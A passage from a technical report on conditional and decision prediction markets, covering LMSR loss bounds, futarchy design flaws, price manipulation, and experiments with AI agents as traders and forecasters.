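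This can't be true of every market maker, because the joint LMSR never loses more than bM ln 2 on M events. With b = 100, that is at most $4.78 for each of the 435 pairs among 30 events, and 46 cents for each of the 44,850 pairs among 300 events. The argument wrongly adds up the losses on the pairs as if they were separate. Thirty yes-or-no results contain at most thirty bits of information, however many relationships connect the events, and the joint LMSR loses at most b ln 2 per bit. A quadratic loss may still be unavoidable for a market maker that is fast enough to use with hundreds of events, but the argument doesn't show this.

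ParlayMarket's bound is also much weaker than the LMSR's. It limits the average loss, so the loss on a particular set of outcomes could be higher. It also includes a loss proportional to b on every round, because the model keeps adjusting to new trades after it has learned all it can. At 0.15 per round, a market that runs twice as long loses about twice as much, whereas the LMSR's limit holds for any number of trades.

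The proof assumes that adding events doesn't slow the model's learning. Rana and colleagues say that roughly 22 rounds are enough to cut the initial error tenfold, and that this number doesn't rise as the market grows. But each round in their setup is one trade on one share, so 22 rounds give only 22 prices, which can't determine 465 unknown parameters.

The convergence theorem also assumes that every trader is informed. Rana and colleagues did test the market maker with some traders who bid at random, but they extrapolated the results for nine events from simulations with three to five. The proof also doesn't consider agents that trade to mislead the model. An agent might buy A, trade combinations that push up the model's estimate of A, and then sell. In an LMSR, a round trip like this can't make money unless someone else trades in between, because the total cost depends only on the net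 number of shares bought. ParlayMarket has no such guarantee, which is a good reason to cap the stakes of anonymous AI agents.

### The Kalshi replay

Rana and colleagues also replayed real trades from Kalshi's basketball markets on March 7, 2026. The trades covered 732 single-event markets on six games and 5,918 listed combinations of two to ten events. They fitted one model for each game and used it in two ways. In the first, a standalone dealer quoted prices only for combinations, and the replay counted a trade if the dealer's price was no higher than what the customer had paid. In the second, a full market maker also ran the single-event markets and accepted every trade.

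| Seller of the combinations | Trades | Share of trades won by the seller | Profit | Profit per trade | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual Kalshi prices | 5,436 | 84.5% | $244,191 | $44.92 | 0.72 |
| ParlayMarket, standalone dealer | 3,973 | 86.8% | $113,985 | $28.69 | 1.00 |
| ParlayMarket, full market maker | 5,436 | 69.0% | $158,578 | $29.17 | 0.71 |

The Sharpe ratio divides the average return by how much returns vary. Rana and colleagues consider the standalone dealer best because it has the highest ratio, but they calculated the ratios from five hourly returns on a single day, far too few to tell a ratio of 1.00 from one of 0.72. The actual Kalshi prices produced more than twice the standalone dealer's profit.

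Profit is also the wrong measure for an operator that wants conditional beliefs, because such an operator expects to pay for information. Sports bettors overpay for combinations, so a seller can profit without knowing much about how events are linked. The replay results don't show whether the model's probabilities were more accurate than Kalshi's prices.

The same paper has better evidence that today's exchanges serve conditional questions badly. On Kalshi, dealers quote prices for combinations on request, and the gap between their buying and selling prices is widest for the simplest combinations:

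| Kalshi market | Number of markets | Average gap between buying and selling price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single events | 999 | 5.1 cents |
| Combinations of two events | 43 | 26.0 cents |
| Combinations of three | 58 | 22.2 cents |
| Combinations of four | 56 | 14.8 cents |
| Combinations of five or more | 392 | 8.7 cents |

A bet on B given A needs only a two-event combination. If A costs 50 cents, a 26-cent gap on "A and B" leaves a range of 52 percentage points for B given A. Of 33 quotes that combined a basketball result with a tennis result, 13 were impossible under any probabilities because they cost more than one of the two results did alone. In one case, the combination cost 80 cents, while the separate results cost 82 and 14 cents.

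ParlayMarket doesn't list conditional bets, but an agent can build one by buying "A and B" shares and selling just enough A-tokens to pay for them. The combined bet costs nothing if A fails. In the joint LMSR, this pair of trades leaves the probability of A unchanged, but in ParlayMarket each trade shifts the parameters separately, so the probability of A can change. The operator would also need a separate program to check deposits, and could use the account trees that Laskey and colleagues build from an agent's own bets.

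### Choosing by size and links

Before giving up exact prices, an operator should check whether it can ask about fewer events. If its list covers unrelated topics, it can also give each topic its own market. Agents don't have to deposit more as a result, because bets on unrelated events need separate deposits anyway.

The table applies to each group of related events separately:

| Events in the group | Links between them | Market maker | Bet on B given A | Solvency check | Main drawback |
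| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to about 30 | Any | LMSR with every weight stored | Free if A fails; A's price unchanged | Exact, by scanning all outcomes | Memory doubles with each event |
| Hundreds | Sparse, with clusters of about 10 events or fewer | LMSR on a junction tree | Free if A fails; A's price unchanged | Exact, by working along the tree | New links need larger bets, or the operator refuses them |
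| More than 30 | Dense, and mostly logical, as in tournaments and elections | Separate markets with repairs | Free if A fails; repairs can shift A's price | One integer program, or a deposit rounded up | Larger worst-case loss |
| More than 30 | Dense, and mostly statistical | Pairwise model such as ParlayMarket, with capped stakes | Free if A fails, when built from two trades; A's price can shift | Separate program for each agent's own bets | No fixed limit on loss, and poor prices if few agents trade combinations |

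## When prices affect whether the condition happens

Most of the designs so far assume that agents can't influence whether A happens. In a decision market they can, because the operator picks the option with the highest conditional price and cancels the bets on the rest, as in the market for Ethereum proposals. An agent's trade can therefore lower an option's price enough that the operator rejects the option and cancels the trade.

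### A correction that cancels its own bet

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market's estimate of the chance of a profit is 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last agent to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 33% chance.

If the agent lowers solar's price to 33%, the company picks wind, the market cancels the solar bet, and the agent earns nothing. The agent does better by also lying about wind and pushing its price below 33%, because the company then picks solar and the market cancels the wind bet instead. With an LMSR at b = 100, the agent then expects to make $23.10 on solar.

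The agent could also stop early. If it lowers solar only to 41%, solar keeps its lead and the agent expects to make $21.86. The company then invests in solar, although the agent knows that wind is better. Capital is free in this example, so none of the remedies for lockup would help.

An agent that thinks an option is underrated doesn't have this problem, because its purchases make that option more likely to be chosen. Decision markets should therefore be better at finding underrated options than at rejecting overrated ones.

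### Random choice and scaled payments

According to Chen and colleagues, Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a forecaster can't have a strict incentive to be honest if its forecast fully determines the choice. Chen and colleagues proved a similar result for markets, where honest reporting is always the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices are.

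Suppose that at some prices the company would never pick wind, and that two agents agree about solar but disagree about wind. Bets on wind never settle at those prices, so the same report is best for both agents, but it can't be honest for both.

Random choice works if the operator also divides each payment by the chance of the option it picked. If solar had a 10% chance and was picked, the operator pays ten times as much. The larger payment offsets the smaller chance of being paid, so the agent expects to earn what it would in an ordinary market on solar. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to the ones they are less likely to mark.

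Suppose the company picks the option with the higher price 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The agent corrects solar to 33%, which puts wind in the lead. This is what it stands to make at b = 100:

| Rule | Solar picked, makes a loss | Solar picked, makes a profit | Wind picked | Expected profit | Money tied up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest price always wins, with refunds | Can't happen | Can't happen | $0 | $0 | $69 |
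| 90/10 draw, with refunds | +$69 | −$69 | $0 | $2.31 | $69 |
| 90/10 draw, refunds, scaled payments | +$693 | −$693 | $0 | $23.10 | $693 |
| 90/10 draw, scaled shares without refunds | +$1,317 | −$69 | −$69 | $23.10 | $69 |

In the third row, the agent again does best by reporting honestly. Its expected profit on solar doesn't depend on which option the company is likely to pick, so lying about wind no longer helps. Pushing wind down to 33% would just cost it $1.07.

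But the agent now needs a $693 deposit. If it requires a 5% return, the deposit costs it $34.66, more than it expects to make. It would do better to stop at 41%, where solar still leads and the deposit is only $54. Locking up capital therefore brings back the problem that the scaled payments solved.

In the last row, the agent gets around this by buying shares on solar making a loss, with no refund. Each share pays $10 ($1 divided by solar's chance of selection) if the company picks solar and loses money. The agent spends $69 and has the same no-trade band as on an ordinary bet, so at a required return of 5% it lowers solar to 36.5%, which is enough for wind to lead. But the agent loses its stake 14 times out of 15, and the operator might owe $1,386 on shares it sold for $69.

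*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a share-based design with the same expected payoffs as the scoring-rule version. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) adds an insurance scheme that passes the operator's risk to a third party. This insurance should be cheap, as branch credits on a random draw are.

The company still has to accept the worse option 10% of the time. It can reduce this to 1%, but then a share on the unlikely option pays $100 instead of $10. Like the proof for the LMSR, Chen and colleagues' theorem covers only agents that ignore how their trade affects later trades.

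Randomness is unnecessary if agents report without seeing one another's reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under some technical conditions, a fixed rule can then give strict incentives, because each agent is unsure what the others will report and so which option will win. Hiding the reports would be easy with AI agents, but it would prevent them from learning from one another's trades.

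Most of the evidence that scaled payments work in practice comes from simulations. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used these payments to train simulated agents on a problem where the system sees some clues, picks an option and observes only that option's result.

### Seeing A happen and making A happen

A second problem is that a conditional price may not show the effect of A, even when every agent reports honestly. Similarly, Claude Opus 5's 62% forecast of an AI disaster if the United States paused AI training may not show the effect of a pause.

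Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that this makes conditional markets unfit for choosing actions. In one example, firing Elon Musk would slightly raise Tesla's share price, but there are rumours that the chair of Tesla's board hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. Firing Musk would make the rumours more believable, so traders would bet that the price will be lower if he is fired.

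Letting market prices decide doesn't solve this. Suppose an operator flips whichever of two coins has the higher market price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice. But if traders will find out which kind B is before the market closes, the operator will flip B only if it always lands heads. A bet on B then either wins or gets refunded, so traders will pay far more than 59 cents for it.

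Bailey ran this market on Manifold, a play-money exchange, and revealed coin B's type a day before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed coin B's price up to 90%. The prices were right at the close, when everyone already knew coin B's type.

Dynomight then described a version where the error can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that coin B's type is revealed, so the two are equally likely to happen first. If the market closes first, the operator flips B if it has the higher price. If the type is revealed first, the operator flips B only if it always lands heads. If B has the higher price, the operator therefore flips it 79.5% of the time, and B is flipped and lands heads 59% of the time. A share on B is then worth 59/79.5, or 74 cents, so B does have the higher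 price, and the operator may flip the worse coin.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts both examples but calls the problem avoidable. It arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and before the operator decides. Hanson proposes allowing trades by people who know what the decision-maker knows, and announcing the decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, the operator can hold a market before each point at which it might decide, with "wait" as one of the options.

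The commenter So8res objects to Dynomight's argument on different grounds. Traders may overpay for an option that is unlikely to win, since they will probably get a refund. But a trader who pushes an option into the lead should expect the operator to act on it, so they should do that only if they think it is the best option. The market would then rank the options correctly even if the prices were wrong. This argument seems correct when the operator decides immediately after the last trade, but it fails in the 74-cent example, where B leads and nobody can profit by selling it.

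Dynomight also offers a proof that no payment formula can fix the problem if the market cancels bets whenever the final price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders agree about what could happen if the price ends above the threshold, but disagree about the coin if it ends below. Any formula gives them the same expected payment, so they bid the same amount, even though they disagree about the coin's overall chance of heads. This is close to Chen and colleagues' argument about options that the operator never picks, and it has the same solution, which is to make sure bets sometimes settle anyway.

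### Can a market create its own misleading signals?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies aren't enough, because traders' beliefs about what a decision signals can mislead the market even without outside information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The bull would waste money, but people may believe that a country builds such things only when times are good. Bets conditional on approval would then pay out mostly in good times.

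In a numerical illustration of the essay's model, good and bad times are equally likely. The country meets its economic target 70% of the time in good times and 30% in bad times, and building the bull lowers both figures by 5 points. If the market approves the bull 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad times, the country meets its target 57% of the time after approval and 38% after rejection. The price conditional on approval is therefore 19 points higher than the price conditional on rejection, even though building the bull lowers the chance of meeting the target by 5 points.

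The model assumes this link between approval and good times rather than deriving it from traders' behaviour. If the operator bases the decision on final prices that everyone can see, traders learn nothing new from the decision. An agent that thinks rejection is underpriced can also buy it until rejection leads, so that the agent's bet stands. The argument is stronger when traders have to guess the final prices, for example because the operator uses an average over several weeks.

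### Settling only the random choices

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends a design in which the operator cancels every bet 99.9% of the time and uses the prices however it likes. (EDT, or evidential decision theory, judges an action by what it would be evidence for.) The other 0.1% of the time, the operator ignores the prices, picks an option at random and settles the bets. Because those choices are random, the prices estimate what each option would cause. Agents' trades also can't affect which bets settle, so the design solves the solar problem too.

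Randomising some decisions helps much less if the operator settles every bet than if it settles only the bets on randomised decisions. In the bronze bull example, if the operator decides 5% of cases by coin flip but settles every bet, the false advantage falls only from 19 points to about 18. If it settles only the coin flips, the prices are 45% with the bull and 50% without it. *Decision Selection Bias*, an Overcoming Bias post, suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market approves, which does less harm than randomly adopting bad ones. A commenter points out that the bets would have to be conditional on the decision being random.

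At a probability of 0.1%, a market needs to be 1,000 times as deep as an ordinary one to reward research equally well. Drawing one question in 1,000 at random, as described earlier, can reduce the capital required. But the design works only for choices that the operator controls. For example, one commenter wanted to know the chance that Apple would win if it sued them, but nobody can make Apple sue at random.

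### What it costs to manipulate the prices

The bronze bull essay's better objection is that someone may care more about the decision than about the bet. Suppose a government awards a contract by coin flip 1% of the time and settles bets only in those cases. Otherwise, it picks the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that keeps its own price higher wins the contract about 79% of the time, but its bets settle only 0.5% of the time. It would break even only if it lost 158 times the contract's value when its bets settled.

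Defenders correctly reply that the operator would make the market deeper in proportion, so moving the price would cost as much on average as in a market that always settled, but that cost may still be too low to deter manipulation. Under an ordinary LMSR with liquidity parameter b, pushing a price from a correct 50% to 80% costs the manipulator 22% of b on average. To make this cost $1 million, the operator would need b = $4.5 million and would risk losing up to $3.1 million per question. Honest agents raise the manipulator's cost when they push the price back, but only if they have the money and time.

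A commenter on *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* argues that joint-outcome shares resist manipulation better because the market never refunds a manipulator's losing bets. But a manipulator can recreate the refund by adding "not A" shares. The commenter's stronger argument is that agents who sell shares in an overrated option keep the money if the operator doesn't pick it, whereas a called-off bet would pay them nothing.

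But the same feature rewards people for changing the decision whether or not the change is right. Suppose solar is the better choice and traders give wind a 5% chance of selection. An agent buys 100 shares that pay if the company picks wind, for about $8 at b = 100. Just before the close, it uses a conditional bet to push solar's price below wind's. The company picks wind, the conditional bet costs nothing, and the agent collects $100. Other agents can profit by pushing solar back up if they have time. An unpredictable closing time would help, and settling bets only when the choice was made at random would remove the opportunity. The commenter announced a 48-hour Manifold experiment with a joint-outcome market, but no result appears to have been published.

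### Picking the highest of many noisy prices

Prices also contain ordinary errors, and an operator that picks the highest price tends to pick an option whose error is in its favour. Suppose prices are off by about 5 points (one standard deviation, with a normal distribution). The table shows the average result if the options are all equally good, and if their true chances also vary by 5 points around 50%:

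| Options | Equal options: highest price | Equal options: true chance | Varied options: highest price | Varied options: true chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 57.7% | 50% | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 50% | 67.7% | 58.9% |

More options still help if they really differ, but the more there are, the more the winning price overstates the winner's quality. In the varied case, the operator should count only half of the winner's lead over the average. If all the prices are equally noisy, this correction doesn't change the ranking. But an option unlikely to win has a wider no-trade band, so its price can be further off, and it may rank first by mistake.

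As with solar, agents gain by correcting the leading option's price only until that option falls to second place. The leader is on average 2.7 points ahead of the runner-up with ten equal options and 1.8 points ahead with 100.

### Trials so far

The bronze bull essay cites Ford's internal markets, which asked whether customers would like car features if the company tested them. Features with low and middling prices did much worse than their prices implied. The essay suggests that traders thought Ford would test only features with some merit. But Ford later revealed that it hadn't shown some of these features to customers and may have refunded those bets, so the data are hard to interpret.

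In a Manifold experiment, traders used a decision market to choose the group's moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3. Random play would win such a match about half the time.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a more practical trial, in which the AI safety startup Geodesic used Manifold markets to choose research projects for a mentoring programme. JasonB announced that three projects had won and that the market would cancel the bets on the rest. Geodesic didn't randomise, partly because the mentors were also trading, as Hanson recommends. Their trading should reduce the bias from hidden information, but the trial can't show whether the markets passed over better projects, because only the three winners will produce results.

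### Rules for the designer

An operator can treat A as outside the agents' control if whoever decides on A ignores the prices, or if the agents' bets are too small to affect the decision. The designs in the earlier sections then work as described. The operator should still read the price only as a forecast for cases where A happens.

If the operator will use the prices to choose between options, it should at least let informed insiders trade, decide immediately after the market closes, and offer "wait" as an option. These steps are easy to adopt and deal with most of the hidden-information problem, but an agent still gains nothing by lowering the price of an overrated leading option so far that the operator chooses another.

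Randomising is worthwhile when the operator makes many similar choices, controls them itself, and can accept any of the options, as when choosing among research projects or advertisements. The operator should settle only the random choices and sell scaled shares without refunds, so that agents don't need huge deposits. It should also screen the options first. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how people who submit proposals can raise the price of their own proposal without improving it, and concludes that such markets still need human reviewers.

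The operator shouldn't let prices determine the decision if one of the options is too dangerous to pick at random, or if someone would gain more from the decision than they would spend moving the price. Abaluck's proposal for regulating AI companies raises both problems. If a high enough price for "disaster if the company deploys its model" triggered a pause, the pause would cancel the bets of the agents that had given the warning. A regulator also couldn't deploy a dangerous model at random to settle those bets. The regulator would do better to ask the forecasters directly and use market prices as one input, as Abaluck suggests.

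## Running the market with AI agents and testing it for skew

The designs so far assume that an agent has a definite belief about B given A and knows how to trade on it. AI agents often don't meet these assumptions, and changing the contract won't fix that. But some of the earlier problems are easier to solve with AI agents, because the operator can give them money and do their arithmetic.

### How AI agents trade with a market maker

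In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, three language models take turns trading with an LMSR at b = 100, each starting with £1,000. They bet on whether a company will meet a profit target, which depends on three yes-or-no facts. Each agent privately learns one or two of these facts. Their combined information always determines the answer, so a market that pools it should end at a price of 0 or 100%.

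In the easiest version, the shares pay if at least two of three facts are true, and all three are. The first agent knows that one fact is true and should raise the price to 75%. The second can infer this from the price, add the fact it knows, and raise the price to 100%.

In the hardest version, the shares pay if exactly two of the three facts are true, and each agent knows two of them. All three are true again, so the right price is zero. The first agent sees two true facts, can't tell about the third, and sets the price at 50%. The second is in the same position and leaves the price alone. The third should realise that if the fact it can't see were false, the second agent would have raised the price to 100%, so it should sell until the price reaches zero.

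In January 2026, the median market priced the correct answer at almost 100% in the two easiest versions, 73% in the next and 50% in the hardest. In April, the study added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these markets did better in all but the hardest version. In that version, only 16.7% ended within 10 points of the truth, compared with 18.7% in January, although more of the failures ended near 50% instead of at the wrong extreme. Stronger models have come out since and may do better on the hardest version.

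Conditional markets make this inference harder. The third agent can learn from an unchanged price only if an agent that disagreed with it would have traded. Suppose a called-off bet is priced at 50 cents, the condition has a 10% chance, and agents require a 5% return on the capital they lock up. An agent then won't trade if its belief is anywhere from 25% to 75%. Lockup therefore keeps that agent's information out of the price and stops later agents from inferring it.

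The agents lost £46 each on average, but would have gained £25 each if every market had reached the right price. The market maker was meant to pay for information, but it made money because some agents bet heavily on the wrong answer.

Telling agents to plan over all their trades, instead of maximising their profit on the current one, made no difference to accuracy. Their messages also suggest that they don't plan ahead. They revealed more of what they knew in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market continued after those rounds, and not at their own last turns. Not planning ahead suits the LMSR, because the proof that it rewards honest trading covers agents that ignore later trades. Agents that plan better might learn to withhold information.

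With a market maker, agents also don't need to find someone to trade with. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that when language models trade directly with one another, prices settle less reliably than in human markets, and results differ widely between model families. Maresca's agents did well without a market maker, but each had good information of its own and so had less to infer from the others' trades.

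### Why profits are a poor test

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which six leading models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. This gap suggests that profits depend on much besides forecasting skill, including the timing and size of bets.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the trading in four Kalshi events. The small model GPT-4.1 nano traded 2,077 contracts and lost 2.77% of its money. A random trader lost 0.13% on 83 contracts, and a simple rule of buying after price falls and selling after rises gained 1.67%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event. Four events and one weak model are weak evidence about current agents, but the random trader did better than the model mainly because it traded less. An agent in a conditional market can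 likewise avoid losses by never betting on unlikely conditions, even though the operator wants it to bet on them.

A market of agents can also produce reasonable-looking prices that contain almost no information. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran LMSR markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Each agent represented an earlier replication study and bought shares when a new study resembled it; none were language models. In the markets without people, every final price was between 61 and 76 cents. The average was 67 cents for the 17 findings that held up and 66 cents for the 13 that didn't. Adding human traders reduced the average error in four of the six fields, though only slightly in psychology.

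### Probabilities that don't fit together

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. They treated the answers as prices and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. Consistent answers allow no such profit. One model gave 40% to one range, 38.33% to the next, and 81.67% to the two combined, although the two parts add up to 78.33%. A trader could buy the parts, sell the whole, and guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

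The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate.

Even a small inconsistency can noticeably change a conditional estimate when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a model gives 8% for "A and B", 3% for "A and not B", and 10% for A. The guaranteed profit from betting against these forecasts is only a third of a cent per dollar. But the operator's estimate of B given A is 80% if it divides 8 by 10, and 73% if it divides 8 by 11, the sum of the first two forecasts.

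Questions that linked events made the answers less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks together, GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit rose by 0.24 cents, more than its average on single-stock questions. Averaging five answers to the same question helped little because 95% of the answers were identical. Asking about all 14 ranges in one query removed nearly all the inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks usually increased inconsistency, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%. An operator should therefore leave out such remarks and ask for A, "A and B" and B given A together.

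Andrews and Sarkar didn't ask for conditional probabilities directly. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a check that does, using a model's probabilities for A, for B given A, and for both A and B. Suppose the answers are 10%, 70% and 9%. These are inconsistent, because 70% of 10% is 7%. The check finds consistent probabilities to which a trader could move the market prices and make the same profit whatever happens. Here they are 10.9%, 72.8% and 7.9%, and the trader would make about 14 cents across three separate logarithmic markets with b = 100. An operator could use this calculation to repair an agent's answers, but it changes all three. If the agent had thought carefully only about B given A, the operator would do better to keep the 70%.

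### Copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B trade with an LMSR on questions with two possible answers. The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions, with an error correlation of ρₑ = 0.70. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth:

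N / (1 + (N − 1)ρₑ).

For ten agents, this is about 1.4. It can never exceed 1/0.70, also about 1.4, however many copies the operator adds. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5 to 40 copies.

Agents built on different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model toward answers raters prefer. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

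All these models are small or old by current standards, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may make shared errors more likely. Even so, agents that use the same model and read the same articles will probably share many errors.

Shared sources also make prices harder to interpret. Suppose two agents both start at 50% for B given A, and each finds evidence that raises its estimate to 80%. Their combined evidence justifies 94% if it is independent, but only 80% if both read the same article. The second agent to trade sees a price of 80% and has to guess which case applies. The operator could help by publishing which model made each trade, as Begin and colleagues suggest, and perhaps which sources it used.

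### When the operator provides the money

If the operator runs the agents itself, it can give them play money, so lockup ties up no real cash. The agents also have no better use for the money unless the operator provides one. Maresca's agents kept money out of the two-year markets because their instructions included other investment options.

The lockup problem comes back if play money is scarce. An agent with $1,000 for 870 conditional questions will spend it where the expected return is highest and neglect unlikely conditions, just as a real investor would. The operator can avoid this by giving each agent a separate wallet for each question. At b = 100, $460 is enough to move a conditional price from 1% to 99%. That comes to about $400,000 per agent for all 870 questions, which the operator can issue at no cost because it is play money. Chakravorti and colleagues gave each agent $500 per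 market so that none would run out.

Separate wallets also remove one advantage of a market. Yukseloglu and Larbi argue that the best agents will accumulate capital and gain more influence over decisions. An agent that gets a new wallet for every question has the same influence whatever its record. The operator could instead use past results to decide which agents to invite, but if each condition has a 10% chance of being met, it would have to ask ten times as many questions to get the same evidence as it would from unconditional questions.

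Outside agents need a real reward. The operator could pay their owners in proportion to the play money left at the end, but an owner who shares in the gains but not the losses has the same reason to gamble as a borrower who can default.

### Thousands of conditions

Agents can review far more questions than people can, and they can propose new ones. Brown and McCormick show that an operator can add an event to an LMSR at 50% without changing any existing price. They argue that adding events shouldn't be free, because agents could then flood the market with them. Charging the proposer $69 at b = 100 seems a sensible starting point, since each new event adds that much to the worst-case loss.

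Scanning many prices with quick forecasts also produces errors. Suppose 1,000 prices are all correct, and an agent's quick forecasts are typically off by 5 points. The agent will disagree with about 45 of the prices by more than 10 points, and it will be wrong every time. If it moves a correct price from 50% to 60%, it loses $2.04 on average when the condition is certain, but only 20 cents when the condition has a 10% chance. In the second case, another agent expects to earn only 20 cents by moving the price back, so errors on unlikely conditions may last. An agent should research a question further before acting on a surprising first forecast.

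### Letting the interface compute the trade

An agent with the right belief can still make the wrong trade if it bets the wrong amount. Begin and colleagues' agents spent a share of their wealth equal to the gap between their confidence and the price, so an agent that is 90% confident when the price is 50% spends 40% of its money. An agent with $100 raises the price to 66%, but one with $1,000 raises it to 99%, well above its belief. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is only a heuristic.

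The operator can avoid this problem by accepting an instruction such as "set B given A to 0.8" and computing the trade itself. It should show the agent the deposit and the possible gains and losses before the agent confirms, and stop the trade early if the agent's wallet runs out. The market in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* did part of this by listing how far various purchases would move the price.

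An agent trading with its own money may not want to trade all the way to its belief, so the interface should also ask it for its required return and stop trading at the edge of the no-trade band. With A-tokens, the agent only needs to enter its belief.

### Paying for forecasts without a market

The operator could instead ask each agent for the probability of B given A, pay it by a scoring rule if A happens, and average the answers. Agents put up no money, which removes the no-trade band, but they are still paid only if A happens.

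Suppose the rule pays $200 × (1 − the squared error) if A happens. Near 50%, this penalises small errors about as heavily as an LMSR with b = 100. If A has a 10% chance, an agent that correctly believes 80% expects $16.80, but it would expect $15.00 for saying 50%, which takes no knowledge. Ten such agents would cost the operator $168 on average, while a market maker would pay $1.93 in total for moving the price from 50% to 80%.

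The operator could pay only for improvement over a report of 50% by subtracting $150 from each payment. But an agent that reported 80% would then owe $78 if A happened without B, so the operator would need to collect deposits after all. Without the subtraction, someone could register 1,000 fake agents, have them all report 50%, and expect to receive $15,000.

None of this matters if the operator runs the agents itself, because the payments are then only numbers in a record. Asking the agents directly for their beliefs is probably better then, and requires only a few different models.

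*Foresight Arena* shows how to collect forecasts from outsiders without letting them copy one another. Each agent first submits a hash, a short code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline it reveals the forecasts and the number, and anyone can check that they match the hash. The system compares each agent's squared error with that of the Polymarket price, so an agent that repeats the price scores zero.

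Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an operator needs about 350 settled questions to reliably detect an agent that beats the market by 0.02 on this measure. For an agent that always knows the true probability, an edge of 0.02 means prices are typically about 14 percentage points off. If each question depended on a condition with a 10% chance of being met, the operator would need about 3,500 conditional questions.

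### A test for skew

None of the experiments above had agents trade a conditional security, and no published one appears to have varied lockup or refunds while AI agents did so. Maresca's comes closest, but its agents traded one ordinary contract that the market never cancelled. The following test is this report's own proposal:

1. Invent a condition A and an event B with neutral names, so that agents can't rely on what they learned in training. Choose the probabilities and tell the agents the chance of A. Show each of ten agents 20 past cases in which A happened, and whether B followed. If B given A is 80%, one agent's cases will typically give an estimate 9 points off, while all 200 cases together will be about 3 points off. This makes it easy to tell whether the market pools information.
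2. Tell the agents that money outside the market earns 5% a year and that they should maximise their final wealth. The year exists only in the instructions and the accounts, so nobody has to wait.
3. Vary the chance of A (100%, 50% or 10%), the holding period (a week or a year), and the contract, using the five in the table below.
4. Open each market once at 50 cents and once at 95 cents. Without skew, both should end near the same price.
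5. Before each trade, ask the agent for its probabilities of A, "A and B", and B given A.
6. Give the same cases to a control group that reports forecasts under a scoring rule, and average the reports.
7. Run everything with copies of one model and again with a mixture of models.

The table shows where the formulas predict that prices will end if A has a 10% chance, the money is locked up for a year, and agents with plenty of money believe that B given A is 80%:

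| Contract | Opens at 50 cents | Opens at 95 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Called-off share, refund of the purchase price | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| Called-off share, refund of 50 cents | $0.50 | $0.55 |
| Called-off share, refund of the last price | $0.50 to $0.53 | $0.87 to $0.94 |
| Refund of the purchase price, one deposit for both A and not-A | $0.76 | $0.81 |
| A-tokens supplied by the operator | $0.80 | $0.80 |

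The third row gives ranges because the result depends on what agents expect the last price to be. The fourth row assumes that agents find an equally good bet given not-A.

AI agents may react to lockup less than the formulas predict, as Maresca's did. The markets in which A is certain help adjust for this. If agents there buy only up to 78 cents, they are acting as if they required a 2% return, and the predictions for the first row become 67 and 83 cents. The test then shows whether the band widens as A becomes less likely, as the formula predicts.

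The agents' stated beliefs help separate bad forecasts from skewed prices. In Maresca's experiment, the average gap between prices and beliefs was 1.6 points in four-day markets, 2.3 points in two-year markets, and 1.7 points in two-year markets that paid interest. The beliefs were about equally accurate in all three, so the extra error came from how the agents traded.

Averaging the control group's forecasts has a small bias of its own. An agent that starts with no opinion and sees B follow in 16 of 20 cases should report about 77%. Ten such reports average 77%, but the pooled cases justify 80%. The operator can correct for this here because it knows how many cases each agent saw.

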